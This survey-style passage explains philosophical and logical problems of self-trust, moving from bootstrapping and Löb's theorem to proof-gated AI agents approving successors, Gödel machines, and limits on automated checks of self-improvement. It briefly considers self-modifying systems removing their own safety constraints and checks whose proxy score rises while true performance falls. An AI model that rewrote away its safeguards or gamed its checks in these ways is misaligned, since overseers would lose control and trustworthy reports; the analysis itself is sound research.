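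Michael Bergmann defends circular support in a more limited form. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he agrees that someone who has come to doubt her colour vision cannot use it to remove the doubt, because the doubt undermines every belief she would use as a premise. Without such a doubt, he thinks a circular argument can be benign. This distinction explains why circular arguments fail against sceptics, but Roxanne has no doubts about her gauge. She doesn't know whether it works, and she still doesn't seem to find out by reading it.

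Others keep reliabilism but try to rule out Roxanne's reasoning. Becker (2013), in *Why reliabilism does not permit easy knowledge*, traces the problem to too crude an understanding of "reliable". *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) opposes a blanket ban on this kind of reasoning and argues that modest restrictions are enough to answer the objection. Kallestrup considers the attempts to accept bootstrapped knowledge inadequate.

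Alvin Goldman gives the best reason for thinking that some circular checks are useful. If human eyesight made random errors, two looks at the same tree would often give different results, and people would notice. So eyesight can fail a test that uses only eyesight. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.8 to her eyesight being accurate, 0.1 to its making random errors and 0.1 to its making the same error every time. If she looks at many things repeatedly and the results agree, she can practically rule out random errors, and the 0.8 rises to 0.8 divided by 0.9, or about 0.89. Further looks of the same kind will not raise the probability any more, because eyesight that made the same error every time would also give matching results.

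This suggests that asking whether a check could have come out negative separates good checks from bad ones better than asking whether it is circular. Goldman's check is circular, but it could have come out negative. So could Raymond's question, as long as there were fools on the island. Roxanne's procedure could not, because she never compares the gauge with anything. She gets a "match" each day only by assuming that the gauge is right. Much of the disagreement between Titelbaum and the reliabilists is about whether a check must be able to come out negative in a way that the person making it could notice.

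### Trust that nobody has to earn

If no check of a source can be fully independent, perhaps people are entitled to trust some sources without an independent check. The philosopher Crispin Wright holds that every inquiry takes something for granted, such as the existence of an external world. On his account, which Horsten (2021) summarises in *On Reflection*, people are entitled to rely on such a presupposition if they have no sufficient reason to think it untrue, and if any attempt to justify it would rest on further presuppositions that were no more secure. Wright thinks this entitles people only to trust the presupposition, not to believe it. An objection in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that his defence seems to show only that the trust is useful in practice, which a sceptic need not deny.

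If PA is consistent, it cannot prove Con(PA). Still, Tyler Burge wrote in 1998, in a passage Horsten quotes, that our belief in the consistency of arithmetic seems thoroughly warranted and that he thinks it is knowledge. He added that "no proof of it adds significantly to the ground for our belief."

Horsten tries to explain how someone could get such knowledge. He imagines a mathematician who is justified in believing the axioms of PA, accepts them without reservation, and has never considered whether they are consistent. She relies on their consistency all the same. She then reflects in three stages:

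1. She notices that she is disposed to believe whatever PA proves. She goes through the axioms, and sees that she would accept any instance of induction, whatever formula it was about.
2. She realises that if she derived a contradiction in PA, her whole project would collapse. She must now either accept PA less fully or believe that it is consistent. She keeps her full acceptance, and so forms the belief that PA is consistent.
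3. She works out how to code proofs as numbers, and comes to believe the arithmetical sentence Con(PA).

The third stage requires the standard provability formula. With a formula like Rosser's, she might end up with a sentence that PA could already prove.

Horsten holds that her belief in Con(PA) is warranted, although she has given no argument that justifies it. She takes the step without a justification in the second stage, when she keeps her full acceptance and forms the new belief. He thinks she is entitled to this step because she was justified in believing the axioms. He goes further than Wright, who would let her trust that PA is consistent but not believe it. His view does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because she has not derived Con(PA) from PA. She now accepts a stronger theory, and would have to reflect again to come to believe that it is consistent.

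The second stage depends on the claim, which seems right, that it would be irrational to be certain of every axiom while seriously allowing that they might contradict one another. A weaker version holds for people who are less than certain. If someone gives each of a theory's ten axioms a probability of 0.99, she should give a probability of at least 0.9 to all ten being true. True axioms are consistent, so she should also give the theory's consistency a probability of at least 0.9.

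Horsten allows that people who accept the same theory may reach different beliefs about it. Some mathematicians use ZFC, find on reflection that they are not sure it is consistent, and settle for a more cautious kind of acceptance. He thinks this is also rational and may not show in their work. Their reflection had a negative result in a sense, but that result concerned the limit of their own confidence rather than sets.

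Horsten also considers someone who believes everything a guru teaches because she takes him to be holy. She notices that she relies on him, keeps relying on him, and comes to believe that he is reliable. Her reflection follows the same pattern as the mathematician's, but Horsten says she isn't entitled to this new belief because she was never justified in believing the teachings. So reflection can carry warrant from the axioms of PA to Con(PA), but nobody can use it to find out whether she is in the mathematician's position or the follower's, and someone who doubts the axioms needs something else to resolve that doubt.

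### Failing one's own test

The guru's follower shows how easily a set of beliefs can endorse itself. A set of beliefs that undermines itself is more interesting. An essay on an online forum calls a set of beliefs self-ratifying if it implies that whatever produced those beliefs tends to produce correct ones. The essay proposes requiring philosophical theories to be self-ratifying as well as consistent.

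One of its examples, credited to the economist Robin Hanson, is about two brothers. Oscar is more optimistic than Peter, and comes to believe that this is because he inherited a gene that inflates people's expectations. By his own account, then, his optimism has no connection with how things are likely to turn out. Another example is a blogger called Larry, who decides that he can fill his blog with lies because other blogs contain so much honesty. But Larry also believes that other bloggers think as he does, which implies that their blogs are full of lies too and removes his reason for lying. Each man has a belief about where his other beliefs come from that undermines them, though he need not contradict himself about the future or about the contents of any particular blog.

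Passing this test means little. Someone who believes that all her beliefs, including this one, come from divine revelation passes it easily. If the test requires only that a theory not undermine itself, a theory that makes no claims about its own origins also passes. A stricter test that required a theory to imply its own reliability would exclude such theories, but it would be worse. Among theories as strong as PA, requiring each to prove its own consistency would reject every sound theory and accept every inconsistent one.

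The essay's reply to the charge of triviality is that self-ratification is demanding only in combination with other requirements. This is a fair answer for some subjects. A theory of the tides can cover its whole subject without making any claims about the people who believe it. But a theory of how all humans think must apply to the psychologist who proposes it, because she is human. If she avoids the test by making no claims about actual human minds, she no longer has a theory of human thought.

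Failing the test is more informative than passing it, but it does not show which belief is wrong. Oscar can give up either his optimism or his theory about the gene. Critics also questioned the essay's example of Beth, a psychologist who believes that humans only respond to stimuli and cannot reason about the world. The essay argues that if she is right, she cannot know it. One critic replied on her behalf that she wrote her book by responding to one stimulus after another, and that this does not count against her theory. Whether she fails the test depends on whether a machine that responds to stimuli can also represent the world, which is what she and her critics disagree about.

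The essay goes too far in arguing that a set of beliefs cannot be trustworthy if it includes the belief that it is untrustworthy, because that belief would then be right. A careful historian may believe every sentence in her book and also believe, from experience, that a book of that length contains at least one mistake. Her beliefs cannot all be true, but readers can still trust most of the book. Oscar's case is worse because his belief about the gene removes his whole reason for being optimistic. PA with the added axiom "not Con(PA)" lies between the two, since it is unsound but a reader who thinks it consistent can still rely on some of its theorems.

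## What happens when an agent must prove itself or its successor safe

People who doubt their own reasoning can suspend judgement or ask someone else, but a machine that acts on formal proofs follows whatever rule its designers gave it. The simplest cautious rule is to take an action only when the machine's theory proves that the action meets its goal, and otherwise to leave things as they are. A machine that follows this rule is a proof-gated agent.

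Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, asked what such an agent does when it can build its own replacement. They wanted agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern can repeat like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward design fails because, if the agent's theory is consistent and at least as strong as PA, Löb's theorem stops the agent from approving, on general grounds, a successor that reasons with the same theory. They call this the Löbian obstacle.

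### A parent that wants to delegate

Suppose an agent can write a whole number into each of two registers (storage cells in a computer). It earns 20 dollars if the numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12, loses 1,000 dollars if they don't, and earns nothing if it leaves the registers alone. The right numbers are 2 and 6, in either order. If each register holds a single digit, 98 of the 100 possible pairs are wrong, and an agent that picked a pair at random would lose 979.60 dollars on average. Even an informed guess makes money on average only if its chance of being right is above about 98 per cent, so waiting for a proof is sensible here.

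Let the agent's theory T be PA. T proves in a few lines that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12, so the agent writes 2 and 6 and earns its 20 dollars. Now suppose that it can instead build a successor, which uses T and follows the same rule, and leave the registers to the successor. Before it does so, the parent needs a proof that the result will be right:

1. The successor writes x and y only if T proves that x + y = 8 and x × y = 12.
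2. If T proves that x + y = 8 and x × y = 12, then x + y = 8 and x × y = 12.
3. So if the successor writes x and y, then x + y = 8 and x × y = 12.

The parent can prove line 1 by reading the successor's code. Line 2 is the soundness schema, with one instance for each pair of numbers, and T does not prove every instance. For example, the parent can prove that 0 and 0 are the wrong numbers, so line 2 for this pair amounts to "T does not prove that 0 and 0 are right". An inconsistent T would prove that they are right, so this sentence implies Con(T), which a consistent T cannot prove. The parent would never write two zeros itself, but it cannot use line 2 to rule out that its successor will.

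The parent could avoid using line 2 by running the successor's program to the end and seeing that it writes 2 and 6. T can prove this result because the calculation is finite, but the parent would then have done all the successor's work. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares generalized this point in a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), they argue that an agent able to predict its smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. A parent that builds something smarter than itself therefore has to reason about the successor's actions in general terms, which in the register example means using line 2.

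Weaver contrasts approving a single action with delegating to a second agent. To delegate, the first agent must affirm that any judgement the second might make is correct. A machine that plans to rewrite its own code needs the same assurance about its later self, but Weaver points out that it cannot even affirm that its current reasoning is sound.

The difficulty disappears if the successor only hands over its proofs and the parent does the writing. The parent checks the proof that 2 and 6 are right, which gives it a proof of its own. A self-modifying machine could work similarly if its designers kept the proof checker and the controls out of its reach. Weaver considers restricting which parts of its code such a machine may rewrite. He finds the problem much harder if the successor must act for itself.

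### When every action passes the gate

An engineer could add line 2 to the theory as an axiom or, more generally, add "whatever I prove is true", where "I" refers to the theory that includes the new axioms. The parent would then approve its successor in a few lines. But by Löb's theorem, the enlarged theory proves every sentence, including that 0 and 0 add up to 8 and multiply to 12, and the same for the other 97 wrong pairs. All 100 pairs pass the gate, and so would any other action, however harmful.

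Which pair the agent writes depends on how it searches. If it takes the pairs in numerical order, looking for a proof about each, it writes 0 and 0 and loses 1,000 dollars. If it goes through proofs from shortest to longest, it writes 2 and 6, earns its 20 dollars and looks reliable. It finds the short calculation for 2 and 6 first because a proof that 0 and 0 are right has to use Löb's theorem and runs to a dozen pages or more.

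The two agents behave differently when the task has no solution. Suppose the numbers must add up to 8 and multiply to 17. No two whole numbers with a sum of 8 have a product above 16, so the agent should leave the registers alone. If both agents search all proofs of up to 100 pages, the consistent agent finds nothing and ends with 0 dollars. The inconsistent agent reaches a derivation that goes through Löb's theorem, writes whatever pair the derivation was about, and loses 1,000 dollars. Good results on easy tasks are therefore weak evidence that an agent's theory is consistent, because the agent can find a short correct proof before it reaches a contradiction that takes a longer proof to derive.

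Among agents whose theories are at least as strong as PA, only those with inconsistent theories can approve an equal by the three-line argument above. An agent that refuses its equal therefore has a better theory than one that approves it this way. An observer who sees an agent with theory T give such an approval should treat it like a proof of Con(T) in T, as evidence that T is inconsistent.

Loosening the gate while keeping the theory T unchanged does not help either. Suppose an action passes if it is safe, or if T proves that it passes. The aim is to let the agent accept a proof of safety, or a proof that there is such a proof, and so on, without trusting its own proofs in general. Write P(x) for "action x passes". By the definition of the gate, T proves "if T proves P(x), then P(x)" for every action x, so by Löb's theorem T proves P(x) for every x. T remains consistent and even sound,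 because every action really does pass. But that includes unsafe actions, so the gate allows the agent to write 0 and 0.

### A ladder of weaker successors

A theory can prove a weaker theory sound. Let T₁ be T together with the soundness schema for T. The new axioms are about T rather than T₁, so Löb's theorem does not turn them into a contradiction, and if T is sound, so is T₁. A parent that reasons with T₁ can use line 2 to approve a successor that reasons with T. For the register game, adding Con(T) would be enough, since a calculation refutes any wrong pair. The full schema matters for goals such as "sooner or later the controller closes the valve".

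An agent that uses T₁ cannot approve a successor that also uses T₁. That takes T₂, which adds the soundness schema for T₁, and each higher level does the same for the level below it. An agent that starts with T₃ can build a successor with T₂, which can build one with T₁, which can build one with T, where the sequence ends. Designers could start at level 1,000,000, but a machine that improves itself through a billion small changes would still run out of levels. An infinite starting level doesn't help. An agent whose theory includes every finite level can approve a successor at any of them, but it has to choose one, and after it chooses level n, only n further steps remain. Logicians can continue the numbering past infinity, but every descent through those numbers also ends after finitely many steps.

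Each step down also reduces the mathematics the successor can prove. A standard example is the hydra game, in which a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster that grows new ones after each cut. The player always wins. PA can prove this for hydras of each particular height, but not for all heights at once. A theory that adds a soundness schema for PA, in a version that also covers statements about every number, can prove the general result. A parent with that theory would have to build a child that could not prove the general result.

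This is a problem for an agent that wants to improve itself. The tiling paper's core idea is that a self-modification should not force an agent into drastic changes, such as altering the mathematics it accepts or, worse, its goals.

### A sequence that never runs out

The alternative is an endless sequence of theories S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on, each of which contains PA and vouches for the next. An agent with S₀ builds a successor with S₁, which builds one with S₂. If each theory simply has the soundness schema for the next as axioms, the sequence is inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's version attaches a condition to each axiom. For every sentence A, the theory Sₙ has the axiom:

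if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then if Sₙ₊₁ proves A, then A

A number passes the test if it does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, and an agent can check any particular number by calculation. If ZF is consistent, every number passes, so S₀ can check 0 and then rely on S₁, S₁ can check 1 and then rely on S₂, and so on. Every agent in the line can approve the next, and no agent uses a theory weaker than PA.

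The theories are consistent if ZF is. Suppose S₀ proved a contradiction:

1. The axioms of PA are true, so the proof must use a false axiom of the new kind. Such an axiom of S₀ is false only if 0 passes the test and S₁ proves something false.
2. The proof in S₁ must also use a false axiom, so 1 passes the test and S₂ proves something false.
3. The same reasoning applies at every later stage, so every number passes the test. ZF is therefore consistent.

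This argument shows that if S₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent. It uses only a modest extension of PA, and ZF can prove everything that extension proves. If S₀ were inconsistent, ZF could prove that by calculation and would then prove its own consistency, which a consistent ZF cannot do.

But S₀ also proves that ZF is inconsistent. Let F be the sentence "some number fails the test". Sₙ₊₁ is "right about F" if the following conditional holds: if Sₙ₊₁ proves F, then F is true. Let P be the sentence "for every n, if Sₙ₊₁ is right about F, then F is true".

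1. Suppose PA proves P. Then so does every theory in the sequence. Each one can argue that either its own number fails the test, which makes F true, or it passes, in which case the next theory is right about F and P again makes F true. So every theory in the sequence proves F.
2. If every theory in the sequence proves F, then F is true as long as any later theory is right about it. That is what P states.
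3. PA can carry out these steps, so it proves "if PA proves P, then P". By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
4. By the argument in line 1, S₀ proves F.

An agent with S₀ is thus in the position of the theory U, which is consistent but proves that PA is inconsistent. The agent likewise proves that some number will fail the test, although none does if ZF is consistent. This false belief does no harm in the register game, because the theories only need to be consistent for the agent and all its successors to write 2 and 6.

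The problem would show up if the agent were offered a different deal, in which it pays 1,000 dollars now to start a search for a contradiction in ZF and receives 1,020 dollars when the search succeeds. S₀ proves that the search will succeed, so paying passes the gate with an expected profit of 20 dollars, and the agent's successors would accept the same offer. But if ZF is consistent, the search never ends and the agent never gets its money back.

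So an agent can approve an unlimited line of successors without making its theory inconsistent, and still hold a false belief that it passes on to all of them. Weaver calls such constructions clever but notes their "nonstandard flavor". Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe parametric polymorphism, a construction that avoids the false theorem and relies on a number about which the theory can prove almost nothing.

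### What the Gödel machine takes for granted

Ten years earlier, Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) had proposed a machine that rewrites its own code whenever it proves that doing so is useful. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe how each instruction changes its memory, what rewards and costs it receives, what its designers know about the environment, and its own initial code. They also define a utility function, such as the expected total of future rewards.

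The machine searches for a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem, which states that switching to a particular new program now gives higher utility than keeping the current one. When it finds one, it switches. The new program can replace any part of the old one, and Schmidhuber's survey *2006* (2007) even allows for rewrites that destroy the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber claims that each of these rewrites is globally optimal. The utility of keeping the current program already reflects any better rewrite it might find later, because keeping the program includes letting it continue to search. As *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates it, making the switch has higher utility than letting the search continue and produce any other switch.

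The theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, but the machine never has to prove this. Schmidhuber designed the instructions that extend a proof so that they cannot insert an incorrect theorem, which protects against errors in the derivation but not in the axioms. One of his sample axioms adds 3 to the machine's total reward whenever a certain input arrives. Suppose an engineer accidentally adds another axiom by which the same input adds 2. The two axioms conflict only if the input arrives. Once the machine records the input's arrival as a fact, it can prove that 3 = 2, and therefore that any possible rewrite is useful.

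Consistency is not enough for claims about utility over an unlimited future, as S₀ and the search through ZF show. The axioms about hardware and environment also have to be true of the actual machine and its surroundings.

Because of the Löbian obstacle, people can sometimes see the value of a rewrite that the machine has to reject. When a rewrite is good only because the machine's future proofs will be right, the machine needs its own soundness schema to show this. Its designers, who believe the axioms, can reasonably conclude that proofs from those axioms will be right. This makes Schmidhuber's position hard to accept. He grants that the machine must ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove, but he thinks this need not worry anyone because, if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, "humans cannot do much either".

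Other rewrites don't raise the problem. To replace a slow sorting routine in the problem solver with a faster one, the machine has to prove that both give the same output and that the new one takes fewer steps. That proof doesn't depend on whether the machine's axioms are sound.

### Is the obstacle an artefact of demanding proof?

The sorting example supports a criticism that researchers familiar with program verification raised soon after the tiling paper. No method can decide for every program whether it is safe, but a self-improving agent doesn't need such a method, because it can choose modifications that are easy to check. It might divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups, list every way the new program could move the world from one group to another, and verify that no sequence of moves leads to harm. It could also run the proposed successor in a simulation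 and observe it. The critics added that people predict their own behaviour fairly well without meeting the Löbian obstacle, and asked why a machine should be different.

Defenders of the research replied that these methods depend on understanding the successor in detail. Each successor will build another, and the millionth may use designs that the first agent could not understand. The only available argument for trusting it is that a trustworthy agent built it, and so on back to the first agent. That argument works only if each parent concludes that what its successor proves is true, which is line 2 again.

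They also thought that ordinary reasoning was too unreliable for a long series of changes. If each of a billion changes has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being a serious mistake, an agent should expect a thousand serious mistakes. To keep the chance of any serious mistake below 1 per cent, the chance per change would have to be about one in 100 billion. Proofs could help because they all depend on the same axioms. A one-in-1,000 chance that the axioms are wrong would apply once to the whole series instead of growing with every change.

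The critics seem right that the obstacle leaves many useful modifications open, and nobody has shown that it would stop a practical system. The defenders have the better argument about open-ended delegation, since a thorough check of the first successor is little evidence of what the millionth will do. But they have shown only that an agent would need some general reason to trust its successors, not that the reason must be a formal proof.

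Fallenstein and Soares concede much of this. They think real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They study proofs because they know of no better formal model of abstract reasoning about a successor, and they hope the results will carry over to other kinds of reasoning. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff likewise present their agents as a model of self-modification. *Seeking Collaborators*, an online call for more people to work on tiling, uses tiling as a test under which a design is in some sense "no good" if an agent built to it would, given the choice, turn itself into something that no longer fits the design. One motive is the worry that an AI system might remove its own safety constraints. The plain proof-gated agent does badly on this test because it can approve a weaker successor but not an equal one. The agent with the inconsistent theory approves its equal,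 but it would approve anything else too, so the test is useful only if the agent must also reject bad successors.

Some later proposals drop the demand that caused the problem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents that trust particular beliefs for which they have good reasons but have no general confidence in their own beliefs. Löb's theorem is not derivable in this logic. The paper presents such agents as more realistic, and as a plausible description of people. But the parent needed general confidence in T to approve its successor, so an agent without it must find some other ground for delegating. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof for each rewrite with a statistical certificate, because proofs are hard to obtain for systems that learn from noisy data. The machine limits the risk of wrong changes over a whole series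 of rewrites, but some changes will still be mistakes and it will miss some improvements.

Dropping the demand for proof removes Löb's theorem from the problem, but every automatic check has a related limit. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider any program, such as a test suite or an automated reviewer, that always stops and either accepts or rejects a proposed update. Suppose the current agent outputs 0 and an update counts as an improvement if it outputs 1. They construct an update that runs the checking program on itself, then outputs 0 if the check accepts and 1 if it rejects. The check is wrong in both cases, because the update is not an improvement if accepted and is an improvement if rejected. So no such check can accept every improvement and reject everything else. Adding randomness doesn't help, because a program can work through every possible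 sequence of coin flips and calculate how likely the check is to accept.

A check can search for a proof, up to some fixed length, that the update outputs 1. If it found one, it would accept the update, which would then output 0. The theory could also prove by calculation that the output is 0, so it would be inconsistent. A check based on a consistent theory therefore finds no such proof, rejects the update and misses an improvement. If the theory has a contradiction short enough for the search to find, the check accepts an update that is no better than the current agent.

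Moser and colleagues show that the limit no longer applies when the check uses a score that it can compute in a fixed time and chooses from a finite list of proposals. The check can then score every proposal and will find an improvement in that score whenever the list contains one. But the score is only a substitute for what the designers care about. Moser and colleagues also construct a series of updates in which the score rises at every step while the agent's true performance falls.

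## Ways for an agent to trust itself without proving itself sound

The Löbian obstacle keeps a proof-gated agent from approving its equal, so researchers have looked for other ways such an agent could trust itself. Some replace truth with a weaker notion, some limit how far the trust extends, and others change the rules for belief or use probabilities instead of proofs. The value of an agent's self-endorsement to an observer depends on whether a badly built agent would endorse itself just as readily.

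### Assertible instead of true

Weaver adds a new predicate to arithmetic, "is assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. The justification can be any conclusive argument, not only a proof in one fixed theory. His axioms are:

1. "A or B" is assertible exactly when A is assertible or B is.
2. "A and B" is assertible exactly when both are.
3. If A(n) is assertible for some number n, so is "there is an n such that A(n)".
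4. "For all n, A(n)" is assertible exactly when A(n) is assertible for every n.
5. If A and "if A then B" are both assertible, so is B.
6. If A, then A is assertible.

Weaver calls the last axiom capture. He leaves out its converse, release ("if A is assertible, then A"), because assuming it would mean assuming that every justification is sound, including those that rely on release. He also doesn't assume that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false.

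A sentence L that states "L is not assertible" shows why release must be dropped. If L were true, it would not be assertible, but by capture it would be, so L is false. With release, anything assertible is true, so L, being false, is not assertible. But that is what L states, so L is also true, which is a contradiction. Without release, the argument stops at "L is false" and no contradiction follows.

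Weaver then takes any theory S that includes PA and whose axioms a machine can list, and extends it to a theory S⁺. This has the axioms of S, the axioms for assertibility, induction for the new sentences, and one more axiom stating that all the others are assertible. His Theorem 3.1 is that S⁺ proves "every theorem of S⁺ is assertible". The proof goes through inside S⁺:

1. By the extra axiom, all the other axioms are assertible. By capture, the extra axiom is assertible too.
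2. If A and "if A then B" are assertible lines of a proof, then B is assertible by axiom 5. Axiom 4 covers lines that begin with "for all".
3. By induction on the length of the proof, the last line of every proof is assertible.

No step of the proof depends on whether the axioms of S are true, so the theorem holds even if S is PA with 0 = 1 added. Soundness matters only for Theorem 3.2, which says that if S is sound, S⁺ proves no false sentence of arithmetic, and does not prove that such a sentence is assertible, that its assertibility is assertible, and so on. Weaver proves this by collecting falsehoods in stages. False sentences of arithmetic enter at stage 0, and "A is assertible" enters one stage after A. He then checks that the collection contains no axiom and that modus ponens never leads from sentences outside it to one inside. If S had a false axiom, that axiom would enter at stage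 0 and the argument would fail.

To make assertibility useful, Weaver adds the "box rule", under which if a sentence A licenses an action, so does "A is assertible". In the register game, suppose an assistant with the same theory reports that it has proved that 2 and 6 are the right numbers. The agent can conclude that the claim is assertible and write the numbers without seeing the proof. Weaver rejects the cruder rule of deleting every mention of provability, because PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1", and the deletion would turn this into "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1".

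The box rule also makes a bad base theory more dangerous. An agent that reasons with U, the consistent theory that has "not Con(PA)" as an axiom, never writes wrong numbers under the plain gate, because U refutes them by calculation. In U⁺, however, it can argue as follows:

1. PA proves 0 = 1. This is the false axiom of U.
2. U⁺ includes PA, so U⁺ proves 0 = 1.
3. Every theorem of U⁺ is assertible, so 0 = 1 is assertible.
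4. "If 0 = 1, then 0 and 0 are the right numbers" is a theorem, so it is assertible.
5. By axiom 5, "0 and 0 are the right numbers" is assertible.

Weaver himself derives the third line to show that a consistent base theory is not enough. The next two lines follow easily, and together with the box rule they allow the agent to write 0 and 0, or to take any other action. U⁺ is still consistent, and it affirms its own soundness by the same proof as PA⁺, so that affirmation has a likelihood ratio of 1.

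### Trust for an unspecified number of steps

The box rule lets an agent act on another's proofs, but a parent that wants its successor to act needs more. Parametric polymorphism, the second of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions for an endless line of agents, makes each act of trust cost one unit. The theory T_κ adds to PA a name, κ (kappa), for a whole number that the theory leaves unspecified. For every claim A(κ), it has the axiom:

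if κ > 0 and T_κ proves A(κ), then A(κ − 1)

Suppose an agent acts only if T_κ proves that no harm will occur in the next κ steps. It considers building a child with the same theory and the same rule, which takes one harmless step:

1. The child acts only if T_κ proves that no harm will occur in the κ steps after its action.
2. So if κ > 0, no harm will occur in the κ − 1 steps after the child's action. This follows from the new axiom.
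3. Adding the harmless step of building the child, no harm will occur in the κ steps after the parent's decision. If κ = 0, there are no steps to worry about.

This is what the parent had to prove, and the child can approve a grandchild in the same way. Löb's theorem does not make T_κ prove everything, because a proof of A(κ) yields only A(κ − 1), not A(κ).

If PA's axioms are true, T_κ is also consistent. When κ is 0, the "if" part of every new axiom is false, so the axioms are true and so are all the theorems. When κ is 1, the new axioms require only that the theorems be true when κ is 0, which they are. The same argument works for each larger number, so every theorem of T_κ is true whatever number κ stands for.

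Someone outside who accepts this argument can conclude that if T_κ proves no harm will occur in κ steps, then no harm will occur in any number of steps. The agent cannot conclude this. It cannot even prove that κ is greater than 0, since that is false when κ is 0. One worry in discussion of *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* was that some later agent would find that κ had run out and stop building successors. The reply was that such an agent "never 'discovers' anything about kappa" and can always build another successor.

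The same feature restricts the goals the agent can pursue. It could prove "the valve closes within κ steps" only if this were true when κ is 0, meaning the valve was already closed. So this version of the design suits goals of avoiding harm better than goals of getting something done.

Weaver combines the idea with assertibility. In his endless sequence of agents, the first acts only if it can prove that its goal is assertible κ₁ times over, as in "it is assertible that it is assertible that …". The second needs κ₂ levels, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, and each later agent needs one level fewer than the agent before it. When the first agent considers the second's proofs, Theorem 3.1 supplies the extra level it needs. Ordinary whole numbers can't keep decreasing forever, but they can satisfy any finite number of these equations, so adding the new numbers doesn't make the theory inconsistent. Weaver suggests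 thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number, and doubts that the problem of delegation has a standard solution.

Neither derivation depends on the base theory's axioms being true. A parent that reasons with U, or with a theory that contains 0 = 1, can approve its child with the same three-line derivation. This is still an improvement on the plain gate, where an agent's approval of an equal was evidence against its theory. Here agents can give that approval whether their theories are good or bad, so the likelihood ratio rises from 0 to 1, and approval is no evidence either way.

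### Changing what trust or belief means

An essay on an online forum argues that the obstacle was never real. Any agent that acts on its proofs already relies on them being correct, although it cannot prove that they are. The essay treats this reliance as a belief that applies to any proof in the same theory, whoever found it, so an agent can accept its successor's proofs by the same standard as its own. The author also thinks a definition of trust must be faulty if it implies that an agent does not trust itself.

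A critic in the comments repeatedly asked what the agent would do differently. If the agent's reliance on T becomes an axiom, the result is a stronger theory, T₁, which proves that T is sound but not that T₁ is, so each successor must again be weaker than its parent. If it does not become an axiom, the agent reasons exactly as before and still cannot approve a successor as strong as itself.

The critic suggested separating what an agent believes, or endorses when asked, from what it "alieves", or takes for granted in how it acts. A chess program alieves the rules of chess without endorsing them. The author proposed that both agents reason in T₁ but accept only proofs in T. The critic thought this only restated the obstacle, because a logical agent still could not endorse in general the logic by which it acts. The author agreed that it restated Löb's theorem but denied that any obstacle followed.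 The author thought the only question was whether to accept another agent's proofs, and that ensuring the other agent acts on them as promised was a separate problem. The critic thought this second problem was the one that mattered, because trusting an agent means being willing to hand it an important task.

The critic is right about the agent the two were discussing. The essay's idea could work if designers changed the gate to pass any successor with the same theory and the same gate, without requiring a proof. This would not make the theory inconsistent, and it resembles Wright's view that people are entitled to take some things for granted. But the essay holds that every agent must rely on its proofs in this way, which includes an agent with contradictory axioms. The author limited the claim to agents whose beliefs are sound, but an agent can rely on its beliefs whether or not they are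 sound.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* changes the axioms for belief instead. In the usual logics, an agent that believes A also believes that it believes A. This principle, called positive introspection, corresponds to D3, and the proof of Löb's theorem fails without it. The paper drops it and adds an axiom called Reasonable Belief, which says that an agent never believes A while also believing that it doesn't know A. A stronger axiom, that an agent believes it knows whatever it believes, would restore positive introspection.

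Agents in this logic still endorse themselves in one respect, since each believes that it never believes both a sentence and its negation. This follows because one axiom states that no agent does so, and agents believe every theorem of the logic. The axioms exclude agents with contradictory beliefs rather than testing for them. An agent that wrongly believes the valve is closed still satisfies the axioms, and it believes itself consistent just as a well-informed agent does.

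The paper also maintains that human-like agents can consider sentences about themselves, which creates a problem for its axioms about knowledge. Let G be the sentence "this agent does not know G".

1. Whatever an agent knows is true. If it knew G, then G would be true and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know G.
2. That is what G states, so G is a theorem.
3. Agents know every theorem. So the agent knows G, which contradicts line 1.

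This is a version of an argument that the logician Richard Montague published in 1963. It does not use positive introspection, so dropping that principle does not block it. The argument does not apply to the axioms for belief on their own, because they allow beliefs to be false.

### Knowing one's own probabilities

Assigning probabilities to sentences can avoid some paradoxes that arise when every sentence must be either true or false. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász used this approach to find what MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define truth. Their agent gives every sentence A a probability P(A), including sentences about P itself. The reflection principle requires that if P(A) lies strictly between two fractions a and b, the agent is certain that it does.

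A sentence G that states "P(G) is less than 0.5" shows how this avoids a contradiction:

1. Suppose P(G) were below 0.5. The agent would be certain of this, and therefore certain of G, so P(G) would be 1.
2. Suppose P(G) were above 0.5. The agent would be certain of that, and therefore certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0.
3. So P(G) is exactly 0.5.

The agent can know that P(G) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, or within any narrower margin, but it cannot be certain that the value is exactly 0.5, because it would then be certain that G is false. According to Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the result shows that such probabilities should exist but not how to compute them.

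An agent can know its own probabilities accurately even if they are far from the truth. The existence argument requires only that the starting theory be consistent, so it also covers an agent that starts from U and is certain that PA is inconsistent. That agent knows its own probabilities just as well as one that starts from PA.

### Trusting a later self

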